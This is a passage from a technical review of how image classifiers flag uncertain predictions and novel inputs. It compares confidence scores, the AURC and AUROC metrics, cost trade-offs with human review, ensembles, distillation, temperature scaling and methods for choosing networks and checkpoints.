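This helps when a network spreads probability over many unlikely classes. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes. For one image, the top logit is 8 and all the others are 0. For another, the top two logits are 8 and 6, and all the others are −5. The top probabilities are 75% and 88%, so the second image looks more certain even though its top two logits are much closer together. With p = 5, the new score is 1.00 for the first image and 0.93 for the second, so the first now ranks as more certain.

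Cattelan and Silva compared scores across 84 networks using a normalized AURC:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{\text{error rate} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}$$

AURC_best is the lowest AURC possible with the same predictions, which requires a perfect ranking. NAURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the network's accuracy. The new score lowered EfficientNet's NAURC from 0.44 to 0.17. Changing the score clearly improved the results for 58 of the 84 networks. For the others, including the older network VGG16, the top probability was already about as good as any alternative tested.

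After this adjustment, ranking the networks by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Developers who compare networks using only the top softmax probability may therefore reject a good network because of a poor confidence measure they could easily replace. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose p well.

Rabanser and Papernot are more doubtful about simple adjustments after training, such as temperature scaling. They argue that these rarely change how a network ranks its predictions and so do little for selective classification. EfficientNet is a clear exception, since choosing the temperature to minimise AURC lowered its NAURC from 0.44 to 0.20. VGG16 fits their argument better, because changing its temperature made almost no difference.

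### The disagreement over a single metric

Ding and colleagues argued for using AURC rather than error-ranking AUROC. They took a network with 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and found the 300 correct predictions with the lowest confidence. They created an altered version that got these 300 wrong but kept the same confidence for every image. The altered version's selective risk was at least as high as the original's at every threshold, but its AUROC was higher.

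| | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Error-ranking AUROC | 0.937 | 0.981 |
| AURC | 0.0044 | 0.0061 |
| AUGRC | 0.0039 | 0.0043 |

The AUROC rises because the 300 extra errors all have low confidence, which makes the errors easier to separate from the correct answers. AURC gets worse, as it should, and so does AUGRC, calculated here from the accuracy and AUROC.

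Galil and colleagues reply that this case is artificial because a real network that changed its prediction would probably change its confidence too. Among their 523 networks, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the network with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't generally give real networks a higher AUROC.

Even given this reply, AUROC alone isn't enough for choosing a network. If accuracy and AUROC are nearly unrelated, a developer who looks only at AUROC could easily choose an inaccurate network. Ding and colleagues' example shows how bad such a choice could be, even if it's unusual. AUROC is more useful for comparing different scores on the same network, because accuracy is then the same.

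AURC has the opposite problem when researchers want to judge only the score. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) says that AURC mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty, and also reports coverage at a fixed accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns identifying molecules, uses the same kind of normalization as Cattelan and Silva, because a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its score perfectly separates right predictions from wrong ones.

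An earlier correction subtracted the best possible AURC without dividing. Galil and colleagues show that this still favors accurate networks. They compare two networks whose confidence never varies, one 20% accurate and the other 80% accurate. Neither can rank its errors, so NAURC would be 1 for both, but the earlier correction gives 0.318 for the first and 0.178 for the second.

Traub and colleagues object that NAURC still gives confident errors too much weight, because it is a rescaled AURC. They want a metric that always improves when accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. AUGRC meets this condition. Cattelan and Silva prefer to keep AURC because developers may tune a score to minimise it, and a score tuned for AUROC can have a worse AURC.

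This disagreement matters most to researchers who want to compare methods without knowing how people will use them. Traub and colleagues distinguish this from evaluating a system for a particular application, for which they accept selective risk at a fixed threshold. A registry that needs 97% accuracy can compare networks by their coverage at that accuracy. An area under a curve would also count coverage levels the registry will never use.

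### When costs reverse the ranking

A clinic that knows what errors and reviews cost can compare networks by total cost. Suppose networks A and B each handle 1,000 cases. Without any review, A makes 50 errors. B would get 600 cases wrong, but it flags exactly those for a person, who gets 2% of them wrong. Together, B and the reviewer make 12 errors, 38 fewer than A.

B is cheaper if the 600 reviews cost less than those 38 errors, that is, if one review costs less than about 6.3% (38 ÷ 600) of what one error costs. The table shows the totals if an error costs $1,000.

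| Cost of a review | A, no review | B, 600 reviews | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50,000 | $24,000 | B |
| $63 | $50,000 | $49,800 | About equal |
| $100 | $50,000 | $72,000 | A |

The clinic could also have people review A's predictions, but A's confidence is the same for every prediction, so the clinic couldn't use it to choose which ones to review. At $20 per review, it would be worth reviewing all 1,000, which would leave 20 errors and cost $40,000 in total. B would still be cheaper and make fewer errors.

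The result also depends on how often the reviewer is wrong. If the reviewer errs on 5% of the cases B flags, B with review makes 30 errors, and it costs less than A without review only when a review costs less than 3.3% as much as an error. If the reviewer errs on more than 8.3% of them, B with review makes more errors than A without review, so it is worse even if reviews are free.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) instead uses a fixed cost for each rejected input, as Chow's rule does. If an error costs 1, A's average cost is 0.05 and B's is 0.6 times the cost of a rejection. The two are equal when a rejection costs 0.083, which is 0.063 for the review plus 0.02 for the 2% chance that the reviewer is wrong.

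Developers sometimes use weights when they don't have costs in money. In *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025), the total cost of a model is

$$\text{Cost} = w_p(1-F_1) + w_r R + w_c(1-C)$$

where F₁ measures performance, R is the share of rejected inputs, C is confidence and the three w's are weights. The paper finds the rejection threshold with the lowest cost for each of six models, so that developers can compare every model at its best setting. The weights decide how many rejections a gain in performance is worth, so different weights can lead to a different choice.

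An error can also do more harm on one input than on another. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, tested language models on 15,000 questions, half of which they should have declined because of missing information or false premises. A correct answer or a justified refusal earned 1 point, a needless refusal lost 2, and a wrong answer lost an amount L that depended on the question. To set L, language models compared questions in groups of four and chose those where failure would do the most and the least harm. People checked a selection.

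With these points, a model should answer an answerable question when its probability of being right is at least

$$\frac{L-2}{1+L}$$

The model needs at least a 25% chance of being right to justify answering if a wrong answer loses 3 points, and an 86% chance if it loses 20. Accuracy and AURC with ordinary error rates count these mistakes equally.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, while the older GPT-5 answered 61% correctly. But GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, while GPT-5 declined 80%. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for how serious each error is, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.730 and GPT-5 scored 0.735. This difference is small and depends on the mix of questions. If far fewer than half of them had called for a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol might well have scored higher. The comparison also used only each model's decision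 to answer or decline, so it doesn't show how well the models' confidence separates their correct answers from their errors.

### Adding novel inputs to the comparison

None of these metrics measures how well a network flags novel inputs unless the test data includes OOD inputs. Cattelan and Silva's new score improved selective classification on corrupted ImageNet pictures, but the pictures belonged to classes the network was trained on, so the result doesn't show whether the score helps with inputs from novel classes.

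Developers can include novel classes by adding such inputs to the test set and counting every accepted one as an error. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, define selective risk in this way:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{accepted familiar errors} + \text{accepted OOD inputs}}{\text{all accepted inputs}}$$

Coverage is measured only on familiar inputs, so a network isn't penalized for flagging out-of-distribution ones. Like the combined cost rule in the previous section, this definition is too strict for shifted images.

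A system can also use two scores with separate thresholds, one for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and one for catching errors on familiar inputs. It accepts an input only if the input passes both thresholds. The metric DS-F1 combines the share of accepted inputs that the network gets right with the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and the network gets right. It is the harmonic mean of the two shares at the best pair of thresholds. Adding a second score helped when the OOD inputs were far from the training data but made little difference when they were near.

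One comparison used two networks of the same type, both trained on CIFAR-100. The network with ordinary training had the better AURC on familiar images, while the one trained with a technique called CutMix was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD. When the test included both kinds of image, the network with ordinary training performed better.

The result of a combined test depends on the share of novel inputs in it. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, the network flags 5% of familiar inputs and 40% of novel ones, and has an error rate of 0.5% on the familiar inputs it accepts. With these rates, the same network's harmonic mean is 96.6% if 1% of the inputs are novel and 93.7% if 10% are.

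Novel inputs can also change which network is better. Without them, the network with 83% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.88 had a better AUGRC than the one with 85% and 0.80. In a hypothetical case, 10% of the inputs belong to novel classes, and every answer on them counts as an error. The more accurate network gives a correct answer on a familiar input higher confidence than an answer on a novel one 90% of the time, while the other network does so only 60% of the time. The more accurate network then has the better AUGRC, at 0.056 compared with 0.076.

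Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores. The maximum logit had the worst AUGRC on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but the best when the test also included CIFAR-100 images as novel classes. The differences in the second test were small, with an AUGRC of 0.163 for the maximum logit and 0.166 for the top softmax probability. But a developer who tested only on familiar images would have ruled out the maximum logit.

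## How much accuracy better flagging costs

Networks that detect novel inputs well tend to be accurate too, so better flagging often requires no loss of accuracy. When it does have a drawback, this may be more errors on familiar inputs, more errors under covariate shift or more computing time. A method can have one of these drawbacks without the others. A deep ensemble, for example, usually makes fewer errors than one of its members but needs several times as much computation.

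### Accuracy and novelty detection mostly rise together

Galil and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and average novelty AUROC across their 525 ImageNet classifiers, using the top softmax probability as the score. Most network families followed the trend.

Developers rarely choose from such a wide range, since they can rule out the least accurate networks. Among the most accurate fifth of networks, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on how hard the novel classes were. Some drop was likely, because these networks differ less in accuracy. At a correlation of 0.4, accuracy accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the detection ranking, compared with 42% at 0.65. A small difference in accuracy between two of the best networks is therefore weak evidence of which one detects novel classes better.

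For these top networks, error-ranking AUROC was a better predictor of novelty detection. Its correlation was 0.4 to 0.5 across all the networks and 0.54 to 0.77 among the most accurate fifth. Some of the networks had also trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of the novel classes. That training can improve detection without improving accuracy, so it may have distorted both correlations.

A trade-off can still appear within one family of networks. In their companion study, Galil and colleagues found that larger and more accurate versions of DLA, a convolutional network, also ranked their errors better, but larger versions of XCiT, a family of vision transformers, ranked theirs worse. A developer who chooses a larger XCiT for its accuracy may therefore get worse flags.

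Good error ranking doesn't require an especially large network either. Plex L is a large vision transformer pretrained on four billion images, partly to improve its uncertainty estimates. Its error-ranking AUROC on ImageNet was 0.877. Eighteen ordinary vision transformers scored higher, including two small ones with 22 and 36 million parameters.

### Gains, trades and losses on ImageNet

In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues published a benchmark that tests what happens when a developer adds an uncertainty method to a given network, which comparisons between different networks don't show. They applied 23 methods to the same type of network, ResNet-50, and compared each result with the network on its own. The near out-of-distribution (OOD) images came from NINCO and from SSB-hard, a set of ImageNet-21k classes that closely resemble known ones. The far OOD images came from Textures and iNaturalist.

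| Method | Area under accuracy-rejection curve | Near novelty AUROC | Far novelty AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | .927 | .777 | .779 |
| Deep ensemble | .935 | .783 | .820 |
| Credal wrapper | .930 | .800 | .828 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | .928 | .681 | .798 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | .921 | .773 | .780 |
| Laplace | .916 | .785 | .821 |
| Temperature scaling | .914 | .788 | .803 |
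| BatchEnsemble | .912 | .751 | .761 |
| SNGP | .892 | .752 | .767 |
| Posterior Network | .879 | .547 | .564 |

The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is the average accuracy of the accepted answers as the system rejects more and more inputs, or 1 minus AURC. The area would be .927 both for a network that is right 92.7% of the time but ranks its errors at random and for one that is right only 64% of the time but ranks them perfectly. Temperature scaling never changes an answer, yet its area is .013 lower than the single network's, so a lower area doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy.

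Four methods improved all three figures: the deep ensemble and three credal methods. All four combine at least ten networks. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble and the two credal methods that use ordinary ensembles again improved every figure, but the area for the third credal method, which uses Bayesian networks, fell from .993 to .988.

The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It detects novel images slightly better but has a slightly lower area. Developers can run the ten networks once and use both scores, the ensemble's total entropy to catch likely errors and the credal score to catch novel inputs. They would then need two thresholds, and each would flag some familiar inputs.

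The benchmark generally uses total uncertainty for the area and epistemic uncertainty for detection, so a clinic that sets a threshold on only one score may not get both results shown in a table row.

Laplace, which estimates a range of plausible weights around those of a trained network, detected far OOD images about as well as the ensemble, but its area was .011 lower than the single network's. Part of that loss came from using entropy as the score. When Hofman and colleagues ranked the same predictions by top probability instead, the area rose from .916 to .922. On CIFAR-10, Laplace detected novel images slightly worse than the single network, so it does not reliably improve detection.

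Deep Deterministic Uncertainty can improve detection of one kind of novel input while worsening detection of another. It needs only one network, and Hofman and colleagues recommend it when efficiency matters. It improved every figure on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet its AUROC for near-OOD images was .681, compared with .777 for the single network. If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would miss about 84% of near-OOD images, compared with 71% for the single network. This makes the method a risky choice for a clinic worried about look-alike conditions.

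Ten of the 23 methods did worse than the single network on all three figures. They include BatchEnsemble, Posterior Network, ordinary evidential networks and SNGP, which replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. These results may understate how well methods that change the network's design can perform. On ImageNet, the networks started from pretrained weights and trained for only 20 epochs, or passes through the data, mostly with settings from the original papers. On CIFAR-10, where the networks trained from scratch for 200 epochs, the gaps were smaller. SNGP's area was .991 there and Posterior Network's was .989, compared with .993 for the single network.

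### What the computing time buys

The ensemble does better than the single network, but the gains are modest for the extra work. The average error rate of its accepted answers was 6.5%, compared with 7.3% for the single network. By the bell-curve estimate, it would miss about 64% of far OOD images instead of 71%, and about 70% of near ones instead of 71%. The ensemble takes about eight times as much training time on ImageNet and needs ten runs for every new image.

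More computation doesn't guarantee better flags. Monte Carlo dropout used 100 runs per image but had a lower area than the single network, and its novelty detection was almost the same. Galil and colleagues also found that dropout, with 30 runs and entropy as the score, was consistently worse at ranking errors than the softmax probability from one run.

Approximations of an ensemble that need less computation also did poorly. The version that shares most of the network and trains ten separate final layers had an area of .902 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its epistemic score had a novelty AUROC of about .50, no better than chance. The members share nearly all their features, so their predictions differ little.

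Even in this case, the choice of score mattered as well as the choice of network. Ranking the same ImageNet predictions by top probability instead of entropy raised the shared ensemble's area from .902 to .925. Hofman and colleagues, by contrast, describe the choice of measure as nearly irrelevant for selective prediction.

If a review costs $20 and an error costs $1,000, as in the earlier example, running a small image network ten times would add very little to the cost of each case. But the same tenfold increase in computing time could be too much for a phone without a fast processor or a website that checks millions of comments a day.

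### Training on outliers

The clearest loss of accuracy comes from outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. Li and colleagues tested a version with the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p_y(x) \;+\; \alpha \left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x')\right)$$

where x is a familiar image of class y, x′ is an outlier and α sets how much the outliers count. The term in brackets is lowest when the network gives all K classes the same probability. With ten classes, it is 2.3 for an even split and about 6.1 if the network gives one class 99% and divides the rest evenly.

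The team trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the novel-class collections. It didn't help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the outlier photographs. It also lowered accuracy on familiar images, and by more than 10% under covariate shift.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that the network learns to give low-confidence predictions for a very wide range of images. A familiar object in an unfamiliar style may resemble the outliers more than the training photographs. The network then spreads its probability across the classes, and its top answer is more likely to be wrong.

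For a system with human reviewers, the loss may be smaller than it looks. If the network is unsure about the shifted images it gets wrong, the system can flag them for people to correct, which means extra reviews rather than extra errors. But the accuracy figure covers every image, flagged or not, so it doesn't show how many of the new errors a threshold would catch. A hospital that expects to change scanners should measure this before adopting such a network.

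Developers can also adjust how strongly the outliers affect training. Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{outlier}}$$

where the weight λ sets the balance between classifying familiar images and separating them from outliers. At zero, the outliers have no effect, and higher values give detection more importance. The weight doesn't reveal the price of each setting, so developers would have to train networks at several values and measure accuracy on both familiar and shifted images.

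Hopfield Boosting concentrates on the outliers that are hardest to tell from familiar images. Under the paper's simplified model of the data, it picks each outlier in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the image is familiar. An outlier with p = 0.5 therefore appears about 25 times as often as one with p = 0.01.

On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the miss rate at 95% acceptance from 2.28%, the previous best for training with outliers, to 0.92%. On ImageNet, it reduced the rate from 50.74% to 36.60%, so more than a third of the OOD images still went unflagged.

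Hopfield Boosting applies the outlier penalty to a separate output, so it doesn't directly push the class probabilities toward an even split. That might protect accuracy better than the version Li and colleagues tested. But accuracy under covariate shift could still suffer, because both outputs depend on the same features and the hardest outliers may be the ones that most resemble shifted versions of familiar images.

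### Distillation

Distillation improved flagging with no evident loss of accuracy. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher" network, usually alongside the correct labels. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether they were trained with distillation. Distillation almost always improved error-ranking AUROC, with a larger median gain than any other training method they compared, including pretraining on more data. It also improved calibration the most.

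Galil and colleagues also found that distillation improved novelty detection more than the other training methods did at most difficulty levels above 3. At the easier levels, pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more, though those networks had an advantage because the novel classes also came from ImageNet-21k.

These paired comparisons measured ranking, calibration and detection, but not accuracy. Distillation is often used to make a network more accurate, so a large loss of accuracy seems unlikely, but developers would need to check this on their own network. Distillation adds computation during training because the teacher has to process the training images. The trained student needs no more computation to run than any other network of its size.

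Student networks, which are trained to match a teacher network, often ranked their errors better than their teachers did, sometimes much better. In one set of comparisons, developers removed parts of each network and trained the smaller version to match the original. The smaller networks had better uncertainty estimates than the originals, so they flagged inputs better with less computation.

Galil and colleagues leave open why distillation helps. Perhaps it helps because the teacher's probabilities carry information about individual images. If the teacher gives an image 60% for "wolf" and 35% for "husky", the student learns that this image is ambiguous, which the label "wolf" alone would not show.

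Results for label smoothing fit this explanation. Label smoothing also lowers the usual target of 100%, but by the same amount for every image. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, it reduced the area under the accuracy-rejection curve from .927 to .905 on ImageNet and hardly changed novelty detection. On CIFAR-10, it reduced near novelty AUROC from .872 to .767. Developers often use label smoothing to improve accuracy, so a network they pick for its accuracy may flag inputs poorly because of it.

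### The dispute over temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can't reduce accuracy and takes almost no computation. Researchers disagree about whether it improves flagging. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet networks and concluded that it greatly improves error ranking as well as calibration. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that it improved calibration but left selective classification largely unchanged.

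The two positions differ less than they seem to. Galil and colleagues acknowledge that some networks got worse, mostly those with a fitted temperature above 1. These tend to be the overconfident networks that temperature scaling is supposed to help. Rabanser and Papernot accept that a new temperature can reorder predictions and bring small gains, but they object that it adds no new information about which answers are wrong.

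The number of classes may explain part of the difference, since temperature scaling can reorder predictions only when there are more than two classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a lower temperature reduces the influence of probability spread over the many unlikely ones, which may be why networks with a fitted temperature below 1 tended to benefit.

Hofman and colleagues' figures show that a change can make an uncertainty score better at one of its two jobs and worse at the other, though they don't settle the dispute. On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the area from .927 to .914 but raised near novelty AUROC from .777 to .788 and far novelty AUROC from .779 to .803. These changes would fit a temperature above 1, since some detectors of novel inputs deliberately use high temperatures. On CIFAR-10, the area and near novelty AUROC changed by no more than .002, and far novelty AUROC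 rose from .912 to .919.

Developers can compute their own network's error-ranking AUROC with and without temperature scaling on the same labelled validation images. They could also use one temperature for catching errors and another for detecting novel inputs, because both scores come from the same logits.

More flexible adjustments are riskier. Vector scaling fits a separate scale and offset for each class, so ImageNet needs 2,000 fitted numbers instead of one. It can change the network's answers, and in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark it lowered all three figures, to .887, .726 and .738. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective classification.

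### Where the gap to a perfect ranking comes from

At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet18's accepted answers is about 0.5 percentage points below what a perfect ranking would achieve. Rabanser and Papernot derive an upper limit on this kind of gap at each level of coverage:

$$\text{gap} \le \text{Bayes noise} + \text{approximation error} + \text{ranking error} + \text{statistical error} + \text{optimization and shift}$$

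| Part | Source of the gap | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Some accepted inputs are ambiguous even for the best possible classifier | Repeated labels, if the noise comes from the labelling |
| Approximation error | The network is too limited to learn the best rule | A larger network, or distillation from a stronger one |
| Ranking error | The score accepts the wrong inputs | Ensembles, or scores that use the network's features |
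| Statistical error | The validation set is small | More validation data |
| Optimization and shift | Training stops short of the best weights, or the inputs change | Better training, or adapting the network to the new data |

The ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. Suppose the network's answers on four images have a 95%, 90%, 60% and 50% chance of being right, and the system accepts two of them. Accepting the first two is best and gives an expected accuracy of 92.5%. If the score leads the system to accept the 95% and 60% images instead, expected accuracy is 77.5%, so the ranking error is 15 percentage points.

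This breakdown helps explain why accuracy and good flagging often go together. A larger network can have less approximation error, which makes it more accurate, and its probabilities may also rank its answers better. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, more capable networks had smaller gaps. Deep ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most, and averaging several networks usually also improves accuracy. Self-adaptive training, which replaces doubtful labels with the network's own predictions, reduced the gap slightly.

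The gap grew when the team corrupted the images or tested a cancer detector on slides from a different hospital. A developer who trains an ensemble may therefore see a smaller gap on familiar validation data but lose much of the benefit after a change of equipment.

The parts overlap, so developers can't always tell which one a change has reduced. The analysis also assumes the right answer is among the known classes, and Rabanser and Papernot leave inputs from outside the training distribution to future work.

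## How to choose a network before the novel inputs are known

Developers have to choose a network using the data they already have, but its flags matter most on inputs that nobody has collected yet. They often test the candidates on an available collection of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, and the result can depend heavily on the collection. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several detectors on different OOD collections from the OpenOOD benchmark. The miss rates varied so much with the tuning collection that the detectors' ranking changed.

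The ranking of networks also depends on the difficulty of the test images. Galil and colleagues ranked their networks separately at each of eleven difficulty levels. Levels 4, 5 and 6 gave almost identical rankings, but the rankings at the easiest and hardest levels had a correlation of only 0.376. With a correlation that low, if one of two randomly chosen networks did better on easy novel classes, it would also do better on hard ones only about 63% of the time. A clinic worried about look-alike conditions should therefore test networks on images of such conditions.

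### Leaving known classes out of training

Developers can create novel classes by removing some known classes from the training data. They already have labelled images of these classes, which come from the same source as the rest. Mondal and colleagues use such images to choose a detector's settings, such as the level above which it cuts off unusually large feature values. Their method has six steps:

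1. Choose M known classes at random and train a copy of the network on the others.
2. Repeat this with different random choices to get N copies.
3. For each copy, draw S samples of images from its known and left-out classes.
4. Search for the detector settings with the lowest average loss over all copies and samples.
5. Do all this for several values of M, measure each result again on fresh samples, and keep the best.
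6. Use the chosen settings with the original network, which trained on all the classes.

The average loss in step 4 is

$$\frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i,j} L(\phi, f_i, D_{i,j})$$

where φ stands for the detector's settings, f_i is a copy of the network and D with subscripts i and j is one of its samples. The loss L can be the novelty AUROC with its sign reversed. Averaging makes the settings depend less on which classes happened to be left out.

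The method requires training many networks. Mondal and colleagues trained 30 for ImageNet and 50 for CIFAR-10, where they left out one to five classes and chose ten random sets of classes for each number. The number of left-out classes made little difference on a 200-class version of ImageNet, where each detector's average AUROC varied by less than one percentage point.

They compared tuning on left-out classes with tuning on random noise and on familiar images altered slightly to mislead the network. Left-out classes helped most with detectors that have several settings. For PLF, which has seven, tuning on left-out classes gave the best AUROC in 10 of 12 tests on the two CIFAR collections. In one of these tests, PLF's AUROC was 0.654 after tuning on noise, 0.780 with altered images and 0.787 with left-out classes. The results were mixed for detectors with one setting. For one of them, ASH,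 left-out classes never gave the best result in 15 ImageNet tests.

Left-out classes resemble the familiar ones, so tuning a detector on them may work better for near OOD images than for far ones. The ImageNet results for ResNet-50 fit this. Tuning on left-out classes instead of the benchmark's usual images improved near detection for four of five detectors, mostly by a small amount, but worsened far detection for all five. However, the usual images had an advantage in the far tests because they came from the same collection as some of the far test images.

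Mondal and colleagues used classes left out of training to tune detectors for a given network. Developers could also use left-out classes to compare networks, but they would have to retrain every candidate without the same classes, so they would be comparing ways of training rather than the finished networks. The comparison would also mislead them if a candidate's pretraining data included those classes.

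The method needs several known classes. The skin network trained only on melanomas and moles would have nothing left to distinguish if developers removed one of them. With eight diagnoses, they could remove each in turn and focus mostly on the ones that look most like the others.

### How UIMNET selects its networks

*What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduces UIMNET, a benchmark that uses left-out classes only for the final test. It divides ImageNet's classes into two groups by visual similarity, then takes 266 classes from one group for training and 266 from the other as novel classes. As a result, few novel classes closely resemble a training class, and the test is probably easier than the worst case in a clinic.

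Belghazi and Lopez-Paz trained networks with each of eight methods 60 times, using two network sizes, two versions of the design, five sets of training settings and three random divisions of the familiar data. For each method, they selected the settings with the best average log-likelihood on familiar validation images. They also used familiar images to set the threshold for flagging, so the novel classes influenced neither choice.

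The table shows results for the larger network in its ordinary design, with entropy as the uncertainty score. The threshold accepted about 94% of familiar test images.

| Training method | Accuracy | Novel images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2% | 38.2% |
| Orthogonal certificates | 76.5% | 35.8% |
| Random network distillation | 76.5% | 36.5% |
| MIMO | 76.8% | 40.3% |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 36.4% |
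| Soft labels | 76.3% | 31.8% |

MIMO, which trains one network to classify several images at once, flagged the largest share of novel images, but its lead over ordinary training was only 2.1 percentage points. Orthogonal certificates and random network distillation differ from ordinary training only in an extra uncertainty score, which this table doesn't use. The differences of up to 2.4 points among these three methods must therefore come from chance, including the random choice of training settings. MIMO's lead may still be real, because it did better than all three.

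Likelihood on familiar images only partly predicted how well a network flagged novel ones. Training with soft labels gave the worst likelihood and the worst flagging, but Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, gave the best likelihood and only middling flagging.

### Using error ranking as a substitute

Developers without novel images can compare networks by error-ranking AUROC, which requires only familiar images. Among the most accurate networks that Galil and colleagues tested, this measure predicted novelty detection better than accuracy did. The correlations given earlier imply that, in a random pair of networks, the one with the better error ranking would be the better detector roughly 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% for the more accurate one.

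Error ranking was also the most informative measure at the hardest difficulty level, where accuracy and network size became much less useful.

Accuracy can be an even weaker guide when the networks share a design. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that average detection of novel inputs improved with accuracy only up to the level reached by the original training method, then declined slightly.

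Choosing the network that ranks errors best can mean choosing a worse detector of novel inputs when the candidates use different confidence scores. Galil and colleagues found that CLIP detected novel classes well when it used the similarity between image and text as its confidence, but this score ranked errors poorly. Adding softmax or a newly trained final layer greatly improved the error ranking, but novelty detection was then mediocre.

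### Predicting the best detector from earlier datasets

Results on earlier datasets can also guide the choice of detector. In *MetaOOD*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected the results of 11 detectors on pairs of familiar and OOD datasets. They used a language model to turn short descriptions of the datasets and detectors into lists of numbers, then trained another model to predict each detector's performance from these numbers. For a new pair of datasets, the system picks the detector with the highest predicted performance, without running any of the detectors.

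On 24 new pairs, MetaOOD's choices had a better average rank than those of 11 other selection methods. One of these methods always picked the detector with the best average record on earlier datasets. MetaOOD did better than this method with a P-value of 0.018, but a strict correction for 11 comparisons would require a P-value below about 0.0045. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini also did well when given the descriptions, and it consistently chose Openmax, the best detector overall.

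MetaOOD needs no labels for the new data, but it needs a description of the data, which a clinic can't fully provide if it doesn't know what its novel inputs will look like. The system also chooses a detector rather than a network. Qin and colleagues note that it may do worse when the earlier datasets are few or unlike the new one. *M3OOD* (2025) extends the approach to inputs that combine several kinds of data, but it also depends on earlier results.

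A small labelled sample from the setting where the network will be used may be more informative. *SABRE* (2026) uses such a sample to choose among detectors for vision-language models, because a detector that works well on a standard benchmark can, in another setting, rank novel inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. The sample has to be separate from the data used to test the final choice.

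### Choosing when to stop training

Developers also choose among versions of the same network, called checkpoints, because they usually save several during training. Different checkpoints may be best on different metrics. In an example from Lafage and colleagues, a network that labels each part of a street scene reached its best value on different metrics after different numbers of passes through the training data. Their software can save the best checkpoint for each metric or for a combination of metrics.

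Further training may make a network worse at flagging novel inputs even when the usual measures, such as validation loss, don't get worse. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) saved text classifiers at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. The classifiers had converged after about 3,000 steps, and their validation loss didn't rise afterwards. But longer training made novelty detection worse for every combination of classifier and score except one. Colombo and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early. Because validation loss may not show when to stop, a developer could test each checkpoint on classes left out of training.

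These classes shouldn't also serve as the final test. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examines detectors of unusual graphs, which are data made of connected points. Using the test labels to choose each detector's best checkpoint raised its average score by at least 2 points over two other selection rules. For two detectors, none of the gain over the last checkpoint carried over to other training runs. They did worse at the point that had been best in another run than at the last checkpoint.

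### How much the random seed matters

Two networks with the same design, the same training data and nearly the same accuracy can still differ in how well they flag novel inputs. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained the image classifier DenseNet121 on ImageNet with five different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the random steps in its training. The five networks' accuracies were all between 74.25% and 74.46%. But a detector called RankFeat, which removes the strongest pattern from a network's features, missed between 46.6% and 84.7% of the same OOD images, depending on the seed.

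The top softmax probability was much steadier, with a miss rate that varied by only 2 to 5 percentage points between seeds on each of four OOD collections. RankFeat did better than energy on one of three networks and worse on the other two, so someone who tested only one network could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Combining the outputs or features of several networks improved detection and reduced the variation.

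Developers can train each candidate several times with different random seeds and compare their average miss rates. If the miss rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages of five networks each has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance.

Testing on more datasets can help too. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests uncertainty methods for language models. Under a large shift in the data, one method's score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across five seeds on a single dataset, but 0.05 when averaged over three.

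An average over seeds shows which training method is better, but a clinic uses one network. With a score as unstable as RankFeat, the clinic would have to test that specific network or use an ensemble.

### Choosing the network and its score together

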